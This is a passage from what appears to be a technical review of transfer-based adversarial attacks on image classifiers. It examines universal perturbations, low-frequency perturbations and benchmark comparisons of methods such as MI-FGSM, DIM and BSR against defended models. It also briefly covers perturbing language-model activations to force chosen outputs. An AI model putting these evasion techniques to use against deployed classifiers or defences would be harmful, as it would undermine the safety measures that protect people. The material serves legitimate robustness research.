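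Later attacks needed far fewer images without reducing the number of parameters. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) reports that the fooling rate on a ResNet-50 hardly depended on the size of the training set and remained high with only 100 images, both for perturbations optimised directly and for those produced by a generator network. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020), 32 images were enough to make a perturbation that fooled a classifier on more than half of 10,000 other images. However, that perturbation could have an L2 norm of nearly 4,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, twice what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed in their L2 experiments.

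Adding parameters can even reduce the number of training images an attack needs. In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020), an attack that combined an additive perturbation with spatial distortion reached a success rate of about 80% with 1,000 training images, while the additive perturbation alone needed 4,000. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count, because the spatial distortion also changes the image and the L∞ budget doesn't limit it.

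Universal perturbations generalise because different images share weaknesses. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changed CaffeNet's label for each of many images, then used a singular value decomposition to extract the 100 main directions. A random perturbation from the subspace they span fooled the network on nearly 38% of other images, compared with 10% for a random perturbation of the same L2 norm from the whole space. The optimised universal perturbation fooled it on 85%. When an attacker fits one perturbation to thousands of images, every pixel value remains free, but directions that help on many images reinforce each other and those that help on only one tend to cancel out.

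The same training images can also produce different perturbations for a single model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images into five orders and obtained a different perturbation for GoogLeNet from each. The cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

### How much one perturbation can memorise

The goal of a universal perturbation is fairly easy to meet, since any wrong label counts as a success. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) set a harder goal, which was to find a single perturbation that gives every image in a batch its own chosen label. He picked the labels at random, so no general rule connected them to the images and the perturbation had to fit each image separately. Researchers test a network's capacity in a similar way, by training it on random labels.

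Fort added the same perturbation to all n images, computed each image's loss for its chosen label, and averaged the losses. He then used the gradient of this average to update the perturbation, and repeated the process. The network was a ResNet50 with 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the images came from CIFAR-10. At 224 by 224 pixels, every image in batches of up to about 160 had its chosen label after 200 steps. In larger batches, more images in total received their chosen label, but some did not. Fort suspects that the search favoured the easier images. Images of random noise worked about as well as real photographs.

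To test the effect of resolution, he resized 1,024 images to a chosen resolution, added a perturbation at that resolution, and rescaled the result to 224 by 224 for the network. Higher resolutions allowed him to relabel more images with a smaller L∞ norm, while the final L2 norms were about the same. Judging by eye, he concluded that the number of relabelled images grows with the logarithm of the resolution. If so, doubling the width and height gives the attacker four times as many parameters but adds only a fixed number of relabelled images. Resolution also affects which directions the attacker can search, because a perturbation enlarged from a lower resolution can contain only coarse patterns. The test therefore does not isolate the effect of dimension.

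Fort recorded the size of the perturbations but did not limit it, and their L∞ norms were well above the common budget of 8/255. The experiment therefore shows a large capacity to memorise when large perturbations are allowed. The capacity could be much smaller at a limit of 16/255.

Fort trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked the averaged outputs of groups of them. He could relabel fewer of 128 images with one perturbation as the group got larger.

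The information in the labels gives a rough idea of how many parameters a patch needs to memorise them. Choosing one of 1,000 classes takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, so 100 arbitrary labels contain about 997 bits. A patch with 7,500 values of 8 bits each can store 60,000 bits. In principle, 125 such values would be enough, which is fewer than the 147 in a colour patch of 7 by 7 pixels. This calculation therefore cannot rule out a patch that memorises 100 labels. Whether one exists depends on how strongly the network reacts to the patch, which the calculation does not measure.

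Fort measured this kind of conversion rate in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), he perturbed activations, the lists of numbers into which a model converts the tokens (words and word fragments) of its input. The aim was to make the model continue with an exact sequence of tokens. The longest sequence he could force in half of the attempts followed the law

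t_max = κfa/n.

Here a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the fraction of each token's activation values that the attacker may change, with those values chosen at random, n is the number of texts that one perturbation must work on at once, each with its own target sequence, and κ is a constant for the model. Halving the free parameters therefore reduces the number of output tokens the attacker can determine by as much as doubling the number of texts does. For one model with 1.4 billion parameters, controlling the 2,048 activation values of a single token was enough to determine about 120 output tokens.

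In the Pythia family of models, the attacker needed 15 to 25 bits of input for each bit of output. If a patch also needed 25, 100 labels would take about 25,000 of its 60,000 bits. But the rate for image classifiers may be quite different, and Fort's image experiment did not show the same linear growth with the number of parameters.

A search that can memorise does not necessarily do so. A multi-attack has to memorise, because random labels share no pattern. A universal perturbation with the same number of free values can succeed by exploiting weaknesses that many images share, and then also work on new images. Whether a perturbation transfers between models depends on how much the surrogate and the target have in common, and on how much of that the search exploits.

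### A linear example of transfer

A linear example with illustrative numbers shows when a smaller search space improves transfer. Suppose the surrogate's gradient at an image is c + nₛ and the target's is c + nₜ. The shared component c has a squared length of 1. The vectors nₛ and nₜ are independent random noise, each with a squared length of 9 spread evenly over all d dimensions. A perturbation δ with an L2 norm of 1 raises the surrogate's loss by (c + nₛ)·δ and the target's by (c + nₜ)·δ.

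In a space with many dimensions, independent random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another and to c. The squared length of the surrogate's gradient is then 1 + 9 = 10. The best unrestricted perturbation for the surrogate points along this gradient and raises the surrogate's loss by √10 ≈ 3.16. It raises the target's loss by only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, because 90% of its squared length comes from the surrogate's noise and only the shared component affects the target.

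Now restrict the attack to a subspace V that has a fraction r = k/d of the dimensions and contains a share s of the squared length of c. The part of the surrogate's gradient inside V has a squared length of s + 9r. The best perturbation in V points along that part, which gives

- a gain on the surrogate of √(s + 9r), and
- a gain on the target of s/√(s + 9r).

| Search space | Dimensions (r) | Shared component (s) | Gain on surrogate | Gain on target |
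|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 100% | 100% | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Well-chosen subspace | 10% | 80% | 1.30 | 0.61 |
| Random subspace | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| The line along c | nearly 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The well-chosen subspace weakens the attack on the surrogate by more than half but nearly doubles its effect on the target. A full-resolution attack would need almost twice the budget to have the same effect on the target. The random subspace has the same number of dimensions, but restricting the attack to it multiplies its effect on both models by √(k/d), the factor from the white-box formula. This restriction reduces the shared component and the noise in equal proportion, so the target's gain remains a tenth of the surrogate's. A test of low-frequency perturbations therefore needs a comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen frequencies.

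To find when a restriction helps, let the noise have any squared length N instead of 9. The restricted attack does better on the target if s/√(s + Nr) is greater than 1/√(1 + N), which rearranges to

r < ((1 + N)s² − s) / N.

With N = 9, a subspace that keeps 80% of the shared component helps if it has less than about 62% of the dimensions. A subspace with 10% of the dimensions helps if it keeps more than about 35% of the shared component. A random subspace never helps, because it keeps the same fraction of the shared component as it has of the dimensions (s = r). If there is no noise, no subspace helps, because the surrogate's gradient is already the best direction for the target.

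An attacker who can change every pixel value can also use the best perturbation in the table, the one along c. A full-resolution search misses it because the gradient of a single surrogate does not separate the part shared between models from the rest. Restricting the search can reduce this noise, but an attacker could also average the gradients of several surrogates and keep every pixel free.

Real noise is unlikely to spread so evenly, and a network's gradient changes as an attack alters the image. The example therefore cannot predict success rates, and its conclusion depends on there being a shared component.

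### Shared directions in small networks

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked for perturbation directions that fool more than one model on MNIST. For each image, they searched for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that each fooled a surrogate, then tested every one on a second network. Their method relies on the fact that, if the loss is linear and the attacker's L2 budget is m times the size of the smallest perturbation that works, up to m² perpendicular perturbations can succeed. With five times the minimum there can be 25, because the gradient can have a component one fifth of its length along each of 25 perpendicular directions, which is just enough for each perturbation to work.

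With a budget of 5, they found an average of 44.28 such directions per image for a fully connected surrogate network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a deeper target network. Random perturbations from the space spanned by the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found an average of 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 also fooled the target. Random perturbations from the spanned space fooled the surrogate 80% of the time and the target 63% of the time.

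This supports the idea that models share directions, but it doesn't show that an attacker could use one 25-dimensional subspace for every image, because Tramèr and colleagues computed the directions separately for each image from the full gradient. The number of directions also depends on the perturbation budget, since a larger budget lets the attacker succeed with directions that align less closely with the gradient.

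In a separate experiment, Tramèr and colleagues measured how far they had to move an image to reach each model's decision boundary. In the direction of an attack on one neural network, that network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the distance to another network's boundary differed by only 0.32, so a perturbation of length 5 was long enough to cross both. These distances are much more similar than those in the linear example, where the same perturbation is ten times less effective on the target. When the second network had been adversarially trained, that is, trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, the difference rose to 0.63, which was still too small to prevent transfer.

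They also built a perturbation without a surrogate. To attack classifiers that tell 3s from 7s, they subtracted the average image of one digit from that of the other and moved every image a distance of 4 along this difference, towards the wrong digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The perturbation cannot have overfitted to any of these models, because they built it from the data alone. It has a single fixed direction, much like the line along c, but it was clearly less effective on the convolutional network than on the other two.

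A transfer can fail without any overfitting if the surrogate and the target have no weakness in common. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels of every image so that the pair had opposite signs in a 3 and equal signs in a 7. Only the quadratic classifier can use this cue, and it can rely on it completely. Both classifiers could still be fooled, but the attack on each one failed on the other. To fool both, the attacker had to combine the two perturbations. In the linear example, this case corresponds to c = 0, where no subspace helps.

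### Surrogates with too many sensitive pixels

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers seem to share little sensitivity to the same pixel changes. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) marked each pixel value as sensitive if the magnitude of the model's gradient there exceeded a small threshold, and recorded the gradient's sign. When they compared these maps between models, the similarity was close to zero for pairs of ordinary classifiers but consistently positive for pairs of adversarially trained classifiers, even those with different architectures.

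Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between ordinary classifiers. They ran PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255, using only images that all the models had classified correctly. The attack fooled the ResNet-50 on 100% of these images and three other classifiers on an average of 2.8%. A targeted attack at 16/255 made the ResNet-50 predict the chosen class for 99.4% of images, but did not make the other three predict it for any.

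The choice of surrogate had a large effect. In an untargeted attack at 16/255, perturbations fitted to the ordinary ResNet-50 with PGD fooled a ConvNeXt-B on 8.8% of images and a ViT-B on 3.0%. With an adversarially trained Swin-B as the surrogate, the figures rose to 68.0% and 71.4%. In both cases the attacker could change every pixel and had the same budget. In the linear example, this would correspond to the second surrogate having less noise relative to the shared component, which may be the explanation. However, Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that changes as large as 16/255 may damage the picture enough to confuse many models. At 4/255, perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary one on only 5.6% of images.

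They argue that a surrogate with too many sensitive pixels makes the attacker rely on places that the target doesn't use. This resembles the common claim about parameters, but it concerns how the surrogate's gradient is distributed, since the number of free values is the same for every surrogate. Their most direct evidence comes from tests with purifiers, which process an image to remove perturbations before it reaches a classifier. Perturbations optimised through a diffusion purifier, which left few sensitive pixels, succeeded in 80.4% of cases on average against eight purifiers and an undefended classifier. Those optimised through simple blurring filters, which left many sensitive pixels, averaged 41.2% and 45.4%.

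The purifiers differ in more than the number of sensitive pixels. Five of the eight target purifiers also use diffusion, so the diffusion surrogate may have succeeded against them because it works similarly. This similarity would not explain its advantage against JPEG compression, where it reached 82.2% and the filters reached less than 40%. All the purifiers passed their images to the same ResNet-50, so these figures do not measure transfer between different classifiers.

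A model's robustness alone does not reliably predict whether it is a good surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to white-box attacks and compares how well attacks on them transfer. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. This does not contradict the earlier results, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues mainly compared defended models with ordinary ones, while all 68 models here were defended. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that randomly resizing the image during the attack, a common way to improve transfer, helps with ordinary surrogates but often hurts with robust ones. This would be expected if robust surrogates have less noise to remove.

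Changing fewer pixels does not prevent overfitting to the surrogate either. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests four conventional sparse attacks, which alter only a small share of the pixels. They succeeded almost every time on their surrogate, a ResNet-50, but none had an average success rate above 20.27% across five other convolutional networks. A sparse attack uses the surrogate to choose which pixels to change, so it can select pixels that matter to that model but not to others.

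A restriction helps only if it separates the shared component from the noise without access to the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a surrogate's gradient as a mixture of these two parts and cites earlier work that places the surrogate-specific part mainly in the high frequencies. If that is right, and the shared part lies mainly in the low frequencies, a search limited to low-frequency patterns could meet the condition derived above.

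## Low-frequency perturbations and the comparison at equal dimension

Keeping only the low frequencies of a perturbation reduces the number of free parameters and also restricts the perturbation to smooth, broad patterns. If the attack then transfers better, either change could be the reason. By 2018 such attacks had worked well. One group had improved transfer by suppressing high frequencies, another had won an attack competition by smoothing its gradients, and *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) reports that a low-frequency search needs two to four times fewer queries. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) asked whether these gains came from the smaller search space or from the low frequencies themselves, and compared low frequencies with other sets of frequencies of the same size.

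### Confining an attack to chosen frequencies

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For a strip of N pixels with values x₀ to x_N₋₁, it computes N components,

vᵢ = cᵢ Σₙ xₙ cos(πi(n + ½)/N),

where i runs from 0 to N − 1, c₀ = √(1/N) and every other cᵢ = √(2/N). Component 0 measures the overall brightness, and component i measures a wave with i half-cycles along the strip. The constants give each pattern unit length. Because the patterns are also perpendicular to one another, the transform preserves the L2 norm, and an inverse transform recovers the original values exactly. For a square image, the DCT runs along the rows and then along the columns, which gives one component for each pair of frequencies (i, j).

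To confine a perturbation to chosen frequencies, the attacker transforms it, sets the other components to zero and transforms it back. For example, the perturbation (1, 1, −1, −1) on a strip of four pixels has components 0, 1.85, 0 and −0.77. If the attacker keeps only the two lowest frequencies, the inverse transform gives (1.21, 0.50, −0.50, −1.21). The abrupt edge in the middle has become a slope, and the outer values have grown beyond ±1. If the L∞ budget is 1, the attacker has to shrink the whole perturbation or cut those values back to ±1, which restores a little of the frequency that the filter removed.

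The search also has to account for the filter. Sharma and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss at x + M(δ) with respect to δ, where M is the three operations together. By the chain rule, this gradient is M(∇ℓ), the ordinary pixel gradient with the same frequencies removed. In the earlier notation, the columns of U are the wave patterns the attacker keeps, and M = UUᵀ. Under L∞, each step uses only the signs of the gradient, and a pattern of signs has abrupt edges, which reintroduce high frequencies. Sharma and colleagues therefore apply the filter both during the search and to the finished perturbation.

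### Four frequency sets of the same size

Their images were 299 by 299 pixels, so each colour channel has 89,401 frequency components. Keeping the lowest 128 by 128 frequencies leaves 16,384 components, or 18.3%. The finest remaining wave spans about 4.7 pixels. Across the three channels, the attacker still has 49,152 free parameters, more than six times as many as in a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels.

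Sharma and colleagues built four sets of this size:

- The low set contains the components for which both frequencies are among the lowest 128.
- The high set contains everything outside the lowest 270 by 270 components.
- The middle set lies between the lowest 191 by 191 and the lowest 230 by 230.
- The random set consists of whole rows and columns of the grid of components, about 29 of each. The researchers averaged its results over three draws.

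On average, the random set contains 18.3% of the low frequencies and 18.3% of the others. This makes it the control that the linear example showed was needed. They repeated the comparison with 256, 64 and 32 in place of 128, which keep 73.3%, 4.6% and 1.1% of the components, respectively.

The experiments used PGD with momentum, which follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one, on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The L∞ budget was 16/255 for untargeted attacks, which took one or ten steps, and 32/255 for targeted attacks, which took ten.

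The first of the six target models was NASNet, a classifier with ordinary training (a "clean" model). The second was an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. The other four placed a preprocessor in front of that same Inception-ResNet. These preprocessors came from the competition's four best defences: a trained denoiser; random resizing and padding; a mixture of shifts, zooms and rotations; and a smoothing filter.

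In every setting, the low set did better than the high, middle and random sets. It was also the only one to improve significantly on the unrestricted attack, and whether it did depended on the models.

### White-box results

Each cell of the table gives the white-box success rate for all frequencies, followed by the rate for the lowest 128 by 128.

| Attack | NASNet (clean) | Adversarially trained model |
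|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one step | 49% → 42% | 11% → 43% |
| Untargeted, ten steps | 98% → 98% | 96% → 94% |
| Targeted, ten steps | 64% → 64% | 42% → 56% |

On the clean model, restricting the perturbation to low frequencies brought no gain and somewhat reduced the success of the one-step attack. On the adversarially trained model, it nearly quadrupled the success of a single step. Every low-frequency perturbation is also a full-resolution one, so the restriction can't improve the best available perturbation, but it can help a short search find a better one. With one step, or with a hard target class, the unrestricted search stopped well short of the best perturbation. With ten untargeted steps, it succeeded almost always, and the advantage of low frequencies disappeared. Sharma and colleagues conclude that low frequencies make the search faster against the adversarially trained model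 without making stronger attacks possible.

In the same table, an attack of ten ordinary steps at full resolution fooled the defended model on 96% of images, so the model's adversarial training offered almost no protection from an attacker with access to its gradients.

### Transfer results

For the transfer tests, Sharma and colleagues used four surrogates: one clean Inception network, a group of three clean networks, one adversarially trained Inception network and a group of three adversarially trained networks. The success rates below are for untargeted attacks with ten steps, again with all frequencies first and the low set second. The last column gives the average rates over the four preprocessors, calculated from their results.

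| Surrogate | NASNet (clean) | Adversarially trained model | Same model behind a preprocessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean model | 30% → 27% | 9% → 18% | 10% → 18% |
| Three clean models | 70% → 65% | 18% → 46% | 21% → 45% |
| One adversarially trained model | 8% → 39% | 8% → 37% | 7% → 36% |
| Three adversarially trained models | 19% → 62% | 13% → 60% | 13% → 57% |

Dropping more than 80% of the parameters slightly reduced transfer between clean models, but it raised the average success rate against the defended targets, over all surrogates, from about 13% to 39%. Low frequencies also greatly improved transfer from adversarially trained surrogates to the clean NASNet, a gain that appears in the two lower rows and that Sharma and colleagues discuss less. Restricting perturbations to low frequencies therefore helped whenever the surrogate, the target or both had been adversarially trained.

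Comparing these results with the one-step results indicates overfitting. With all frequencies free, the single adversarially trained surrogate produced perturbations that fooled NASNet on 13% of images after one step but only 7.9% after ten. The extra steps improved the attack on the surrogate but weakened it on NASNet. With only low frequencies free, the rate rose from 22% to 39% over the same steps. With one clean surrogate and all frequencies free, it rose from 21% to 30%. The two full-resolution attacks had the same number of parameters, but only the one on the adversarially trained surrogate got worse with more steps.

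Sharma and colleagues say that defended models are roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. This is accurate for perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates (62% on NASNet and 60% on the adversarially trained model, for instance). With three clean surrogates, the difference was still considerable, at 65% against 46%.

Targeted transfer to the defended models almost always failed, even with the doubled budget. The unrestricted attack produced the chosen label on at most 0.2% of images for any pair of models. The low set raised the average to about 1.6%, with a best result of 5.4%. Low frequencies did help a targeted attacker who had the gradients of the model behind the preprocessor. Success rose from zero to 56% against the denoiser and to 33% against the smoothing filter, but only to about 5 or 6% against the two defences that resize or distort the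 image.

### What the comparison rules out

Reducing the number of free parameters did not by itself improve transfer. The high, middle and random sets left exactly as many free parameters as the low set, but they did worse than the low set everywhere and generally worse than the unrestricted attack. The number of parameters also cannot explain why the same low set more than doubled success for some pairs of models and slightly reduced it for others.

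The researchers found the same pattern with two other kinds of filter. One shrank the perturbation and enlarged it again, which reduces the number of parameters much as the DCT does. The other smoothed the perturbation with a small Gaussian filter, which weakens high frequencies but hardly reduces the number of independent values the attacker can set. Smoothing gave the same benefit, which is further evidence that the benefit doesn't come from having fewer parameters.

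In the linear example with nine parts of noise to one part of shared gradient, a subspace with 18.3% of the dimensions improves transfer if it contains more than about 46% of the shared component. The low-frequency set presumably met a condition like this when one of the models was adversarially trained, but not when both were clean. Sharma and colleagues suggest that clean models share weaknesses at all frequencies, so an attacker who gives up the high frequencies can no longer exploit some of them. On their account, adversarial training removed many high-frequency weaknesses but few low-frequency ones. This is probably because the training examples rarely contained low-frequency perturbations. RBC Borealis, the laboratory behind the work, notes that the usual search methods produce high-frequency perturbations almost exclusively. The researchers left open whether low-frequency weaknesses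 are also harder to remove in principle.

The experiment does not show that dimension is irrelevant. Within the low set, reducing the size from 256 to 32 also lowers the highest frequency, so the effect of dimension cannot be separated from that of frequency there. All the models were convolutional networks from 2017 or earlier, and the white-box results show that the adversarial training was weak. Limiting frequency is also not the only way to get past such defences. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which includes the same type of denoiser, the plain iterative attack fooled it on 5.9% of images, while an attack with every pixel value free and an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate reached 73.6%.

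A second experiment gave a different result. Sharma and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps:

| Components kept per channel | White-box | Transfer from an adversarially trained model | Transfer from a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 by 24 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
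| 16 by 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 by 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 by 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Here, using fewer dimensions never helped the attack. The last column is not very informative, because the model gets 12.9% of images wrong without any attack and the transferred perturbations barely added to that. In the other two columns, success fell steadily as the dimension decreased. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the size of the images, which at 32 by 32 pixels lack a rich range of frequencies. But the CIFAR-10 model also had stronger training, on perturbations from ten-step PGD, and resisted almost half of the white-box attacks. That training may have left no weakness at low frequencies. Because the experiment changes both factors at once, their effects cannot be separated.

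### Visibility

At a budget of 16/255, Sharma and colleagues judged the full-resolution perturbations imperceptible but could see the low-frequency ones when they kept 128 by 128 components or fewer. The pictures remained easy to recognise. Fine speckle and broad blotches of the same strength have the same L∞ norm, but the eye tends to average out only the speckle.

Perturbations with the same ε can therefore differ in visibility. An attacker who has to remain unnoticed might need a smaller ε for the low-frequency attack, which could remove part of its advantage against defended models. This does not weaken the case against the parameter count, which rests on sets that all had the same ε. But the gains in the transfer table come with greater visibility, which ε does not measure.

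Some recent attacks favour low frequencies and are claimed to be less visible. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the internal code of an image generator, whose decoder turns the new code into pixels. On 100 images, the resulting perturbations were more concentrated at low frequencies than those of attacks that change pixels directly. The paper measures both transfer and how often people in a user study failed to notice the perturbations, which is a better basis for comparison than ε alone. But the attacks' perturbations differ in total size, so the good transfer may not come from the frequencies. *IDATA* (2026) works inside a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. It perturbs only the low-frequency part of the model's internal representation, on the grounds that changing all of it creates visible artefacts and wastes part of the perturbation budget. Frequencies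 in the internal representation need not behave like the pixel frequencies that Sharma and colleagues found easy to see.

### Later tests on current architectures

Research from 2025 and 2026 does not support a general rule that low-frequency perturbations transfer better. The clearest evidence comes from Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 at 16/255, with every pixel value free, and tested the results on eight other models. PGD with momentum fooled the eight on 63.7% of images on average. A variant that smooths each gradient, and so weakens its high frequencies, averaged 53.5%. Smoothing lowered the success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of the five convolutional targets. This agrees with what Sharma and colleagues found for clean models.

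Transformers might behave differently, because they seem to respond to lower frequencies. Wang, Gao and Xu found that the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy in the loss gradient was 1.75 for the ResNet-50 but 0.88 for a ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filters finished adversarial examples and finds that most of the attack's effect on three transformers comes from the low and middle frequencies, for all four attack methods tested. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) uses the same idea in an attack that strengthens those frequencies during the search.

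Yet smoothing did not help the ResNet-50's perturbations transfer to transformers. On the ViT-B/16, the smoothed and unsmoothed perturbations each succeeded on 29.3% of images, and on the Swin-T, another transformer, smoothing reduced success from 45.7% to 31.6%. A target's sensitivity to low frequencies is evidently not enough for smoothing to help, because the surrogate's low-frequency gradient also has to point in a direction that works on the target.

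*Season* splits each gradient into a smooth, low-frequency part and a high-frequency remainder, steers the remainder towards the background of the picture, and removes any overlap between the two resulting perturbations. Adding this method to the smoothing attack raised the average from 53.5% to 69.0%, which suggests that the high frequencies were worth keeping, but the method changes several things at once. In further tests with five surrogates and two other attacks, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.6. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also objects to focusing only on low frequencies, citing earlier findings that convolutional networks depend on high ones.

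*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take both images and text. Its design is closer to that of Sharma and colleagues because it confines PGD itself to a frequency band. It reports success rates of 79% with low frequencies and 82% with high ones, and concludes that the weakness is not confined to either band. These models had no low-frequency weakness comparable to that of the 2017 defences. However, the test measures the strength of an attack on a known model, so the result does not bear directly on transfer.

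There is less evidence for defended models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the frequencies in PGD perturbations for a standard and an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Perturbations for the standard model had more of their strength in the middle frequencies. Adversarial training therefore still changes which frequencies an attack uses, as it did in 2019. But this measurement does not show that a low-frequency attack would transfer better to the trained model. The gains found in 2019 may be specific to weak adversarial training. Only a new comparison of equal-sized frequency sets on strongly trained models could settle that.

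Other recent work argues for low frequencies on theoretical grounds, sometimes using "frequency" in a different sense. *Exploiting Pre-Trained Models and Low-Frequency Preference for Cost-Effective Transfer-based Attack* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that neural networks learn the slowly varying parts of a function more faithfully than the rapidly varying ones, so different networks should agree more on the slow parts. Here "frequency" describes how quickly a model's output changes as the whole image changes, not how fine a pattern is within the picture, so a fine speckle can alter the output slowly and a broad blotch can alter it abruptly. To suppress the rapidly varying part, the attack adds random noise to the image ten times at each step and combines the signs of the ten gradients, leaving all pixel values free.

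The multimodal attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* filters patterns within the picture. It takes the DCT of the surrogate's gradient and multiplies each component by (1 − r)^p, where r is 0 for the lowest frequency and 1 for the highest, and p sets how quickly the weights fall. A component halfway up the scale keeps half its strength if p = 1 and a quarter if p = 2. Only the highest component is removed, so the attacker can still search almost the whole space. The method also changes the loss, which compares high-frequency features inside the surrogates, so its advantage over earlier attacks can't be credited to the filter alone. If the filter contributes, it does so by changing the direction of each step, while leaving the number of free parameters almost unchanged.

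## Full-resolution perturbations that do transfer

If the number of free parameters caused poor transfer, attacks that keep every pixel value free should all transfer poorly. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers dozens of such attacks. The table below compares some of them, all using the same surrogate (a ResNet-50), L∞ budget (16/255) and number of free values (150,528). The averages, calculated from the published untargeted success rates, cover seven other ordinary ImageNet classifiers, of which three are convolutional networks and four are wholly or partly transformers. The last column gives the success rate on the vision transformer (ViT), which was the hardest target to fool for every attack in the table.

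| Attack | Surrogate | Average of seven others | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6% | 19.6% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 34.3% | 14.5% |
| Smoothed gradients (TIM) | 97.8% | 31.1% | 15.3% |
| Random resizing and padding (DIM) | 98.7% | 50.9% | 27.5% |
| Gradients from nearby images (VMI-FGSM) | 99.6% | 54.6% | 31.9% |
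| Shuffled and rotated blocks (BSR) | 99.0% | 84.5% | 54.3% |
| Search for flat regions of the loss (MEF) | 99.3% | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| Random operators and perturbations (OPS) | 99.8% | 96.5% | 90.6% |

Going from one step to ten doubles the attack's success rate on the surrogate but cuts it by almost a third on the other models. The ten-step attack overfits to the surrogate, and the parameter count isn't the cause, since both attacks have the same number of parameters. The attack at the bottom of the table can also change every pixel, yet it fools the other models almost five times as often as the plain ten-step attack.

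These attacks differ in how much computation they need. Many compute several gradients per step, and Wang and colleagues ask future studies to report the extra computation. They also found that several newer methods do worse than older ones missing from the original comparisons, so a gain reported in a single paper deserves some caution.

The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, even if the model would have mislabeled the image without the attack. This makes its results for an adversarially trained model hard to interpret. Nearly every attack scores between 38% and 51% against that model, and the plain ten-step attack scores 39.7%, so most of these successes are probably mistakes the model would have made anyway.

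### Random transformations of the input

Before computing each gradient, the attacker can change the image at random, for example by resizing it and padding the edges. The attack then maximises the average of ℓ(f(t(x + δ)), y) over many random transformations t. The attacker uses the chain rule through t to compute each gradient with respect to the original pixels, averages these gradients, and takes an ordinary step.

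Part of a perturbation's effect on the surrogate depends on exactly where its pixels fall on the network's internal grid. Shifting the image slightly changes that part of the gradient, often reversing its sign. If the attacker averages 20 gradients computed under different conditions, a component that is the same in all of them keeps its full strength, while one that varies independently shrinks by a factor of about √20, or 4.5. The average therefore favours patterns that work under many conditions. The attacker has added conditions without changing the number of free parameters.

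A transformation can only remove features that are sensitive to it. A pattern that exploits some peculiarity of the surrogate at every size and position will survive any amount of resizing. This may be why more disruptive transformations do better. BSR cuts the image into blocks, shuffles them and rotates them, so the surrogate can no longer rely on the overall layout. This is meant to make the parts of the image that drive the decision more consistent from one model to the next. DeCoWA warps the image elastically to imitate how models differ in the regions they attend to, and averages 81.8% on the same seven models. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing local structure helps more than transforming the image as a whole.

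Smoothing the gradient began as a shortcut for one kind of transformation, shifting the image by a few pixels. To make a perturbation work on shifted images, the attacker could compute a gradient for every shifted copy, move each gradient back into place and average them. TIM assumes that the gradient is the same for every copy, because convolutional networks respond in much the same way to an object wherever it appears. The average then becomes a weighted sum of shifted versions of a single gradient, which is the same as blurring it, so the attacker computes one gradient instead of dozens.

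In the benchmark, the blurring shortcut slightly lowers average success on ordinary models but helps against defences. It raises success from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model before classifying it, and from 17.9% to 25.4% against a trained denoiser. This fits the earlier finding that low frequencies help mainly against defences. TIM and DIM are both meant to handle changes of position, but DIM, which transforms the image and recomputes the gradient, does much better on ordinary models. TIM's assumption that the gradient stays the same when the image shifts evidently reduces its success.

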